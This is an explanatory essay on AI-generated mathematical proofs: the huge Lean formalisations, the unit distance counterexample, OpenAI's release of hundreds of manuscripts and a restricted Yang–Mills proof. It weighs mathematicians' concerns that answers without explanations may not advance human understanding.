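The length of the code doesn't show how hard the ideas are. The Indian Express reports that Claude had earlier translated a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, and specialists understand that proof well. The 17 million lines could contain a few ideas that experts can learn quickly, surrounded by routine detail, or thousands of small steps with no overall plan that a person would recognize. Researchers are now trying to turn the code into shorter explanations, and that work should show which description is more accurate.

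### Whether answers without explanations are progress

Tao said at Caltech in October that further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" now harms mathematics. He compares open problems to lighthouses that help people explore the surrounding area. On this view, failed attempts and partial results often teach mathematicians more than the final answer does, and a machine that jumps to the answer may stop people from making those attempts.

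The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* recounts Gowers's longer-term fear that if fewer people spend years becoming experts, the literature could grow enormously while no human community understands it. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London says that mathematicians need to know why something is true, not just that it is, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). But Caraiani also calls the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it builds on structures that people created. If so, experts may already have much of what they need to understand it.

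The usual reply is that people will extract the ideas from AI-made proofs later. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes this case for the 372 sets of results that OpenAI released on October 6. He has no doubt that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in those papers if they understood them, and he sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central.

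The unit distance proof supports this reply and weakens Tao's objection, at least for problems like it. Most people believed Erdős, so hardly anyone was exploring the area where the answer lay. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine who rewrote the proof, thinks that a similar group of experts could have found the counterexample themselves, but that nobody would have had a reason to assemble such a group without the AI's proof. In this case, the AI's answer prompted people to explore. Tao's objection has more force for Navier–Stokes, where people were already exploring and seemed close to a solution.

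An explanation may not always follow a proof. In the 1970s, mathematicians used a computer to prove for the first time that four colors are enough for any map. They have since found a simpler proof, but it still needs a computer to check its many cases.

The number of new proofs is another obstacle. It took nine specialists to digest the unit distance proof, which fits in a few pages. Victor Wang, one of the nine, thinks people might have been less willing to check the details if the proof had been even a bit longer. OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), only ten of the proofs came with a summary of what the model had tried. The unit distance proof did come with an abridged record of the model's reasoning, and several of the nine used it to see how the model had reached the idea.

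People also need access to the proof itself. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI has shown it only to a small committee of physicists.
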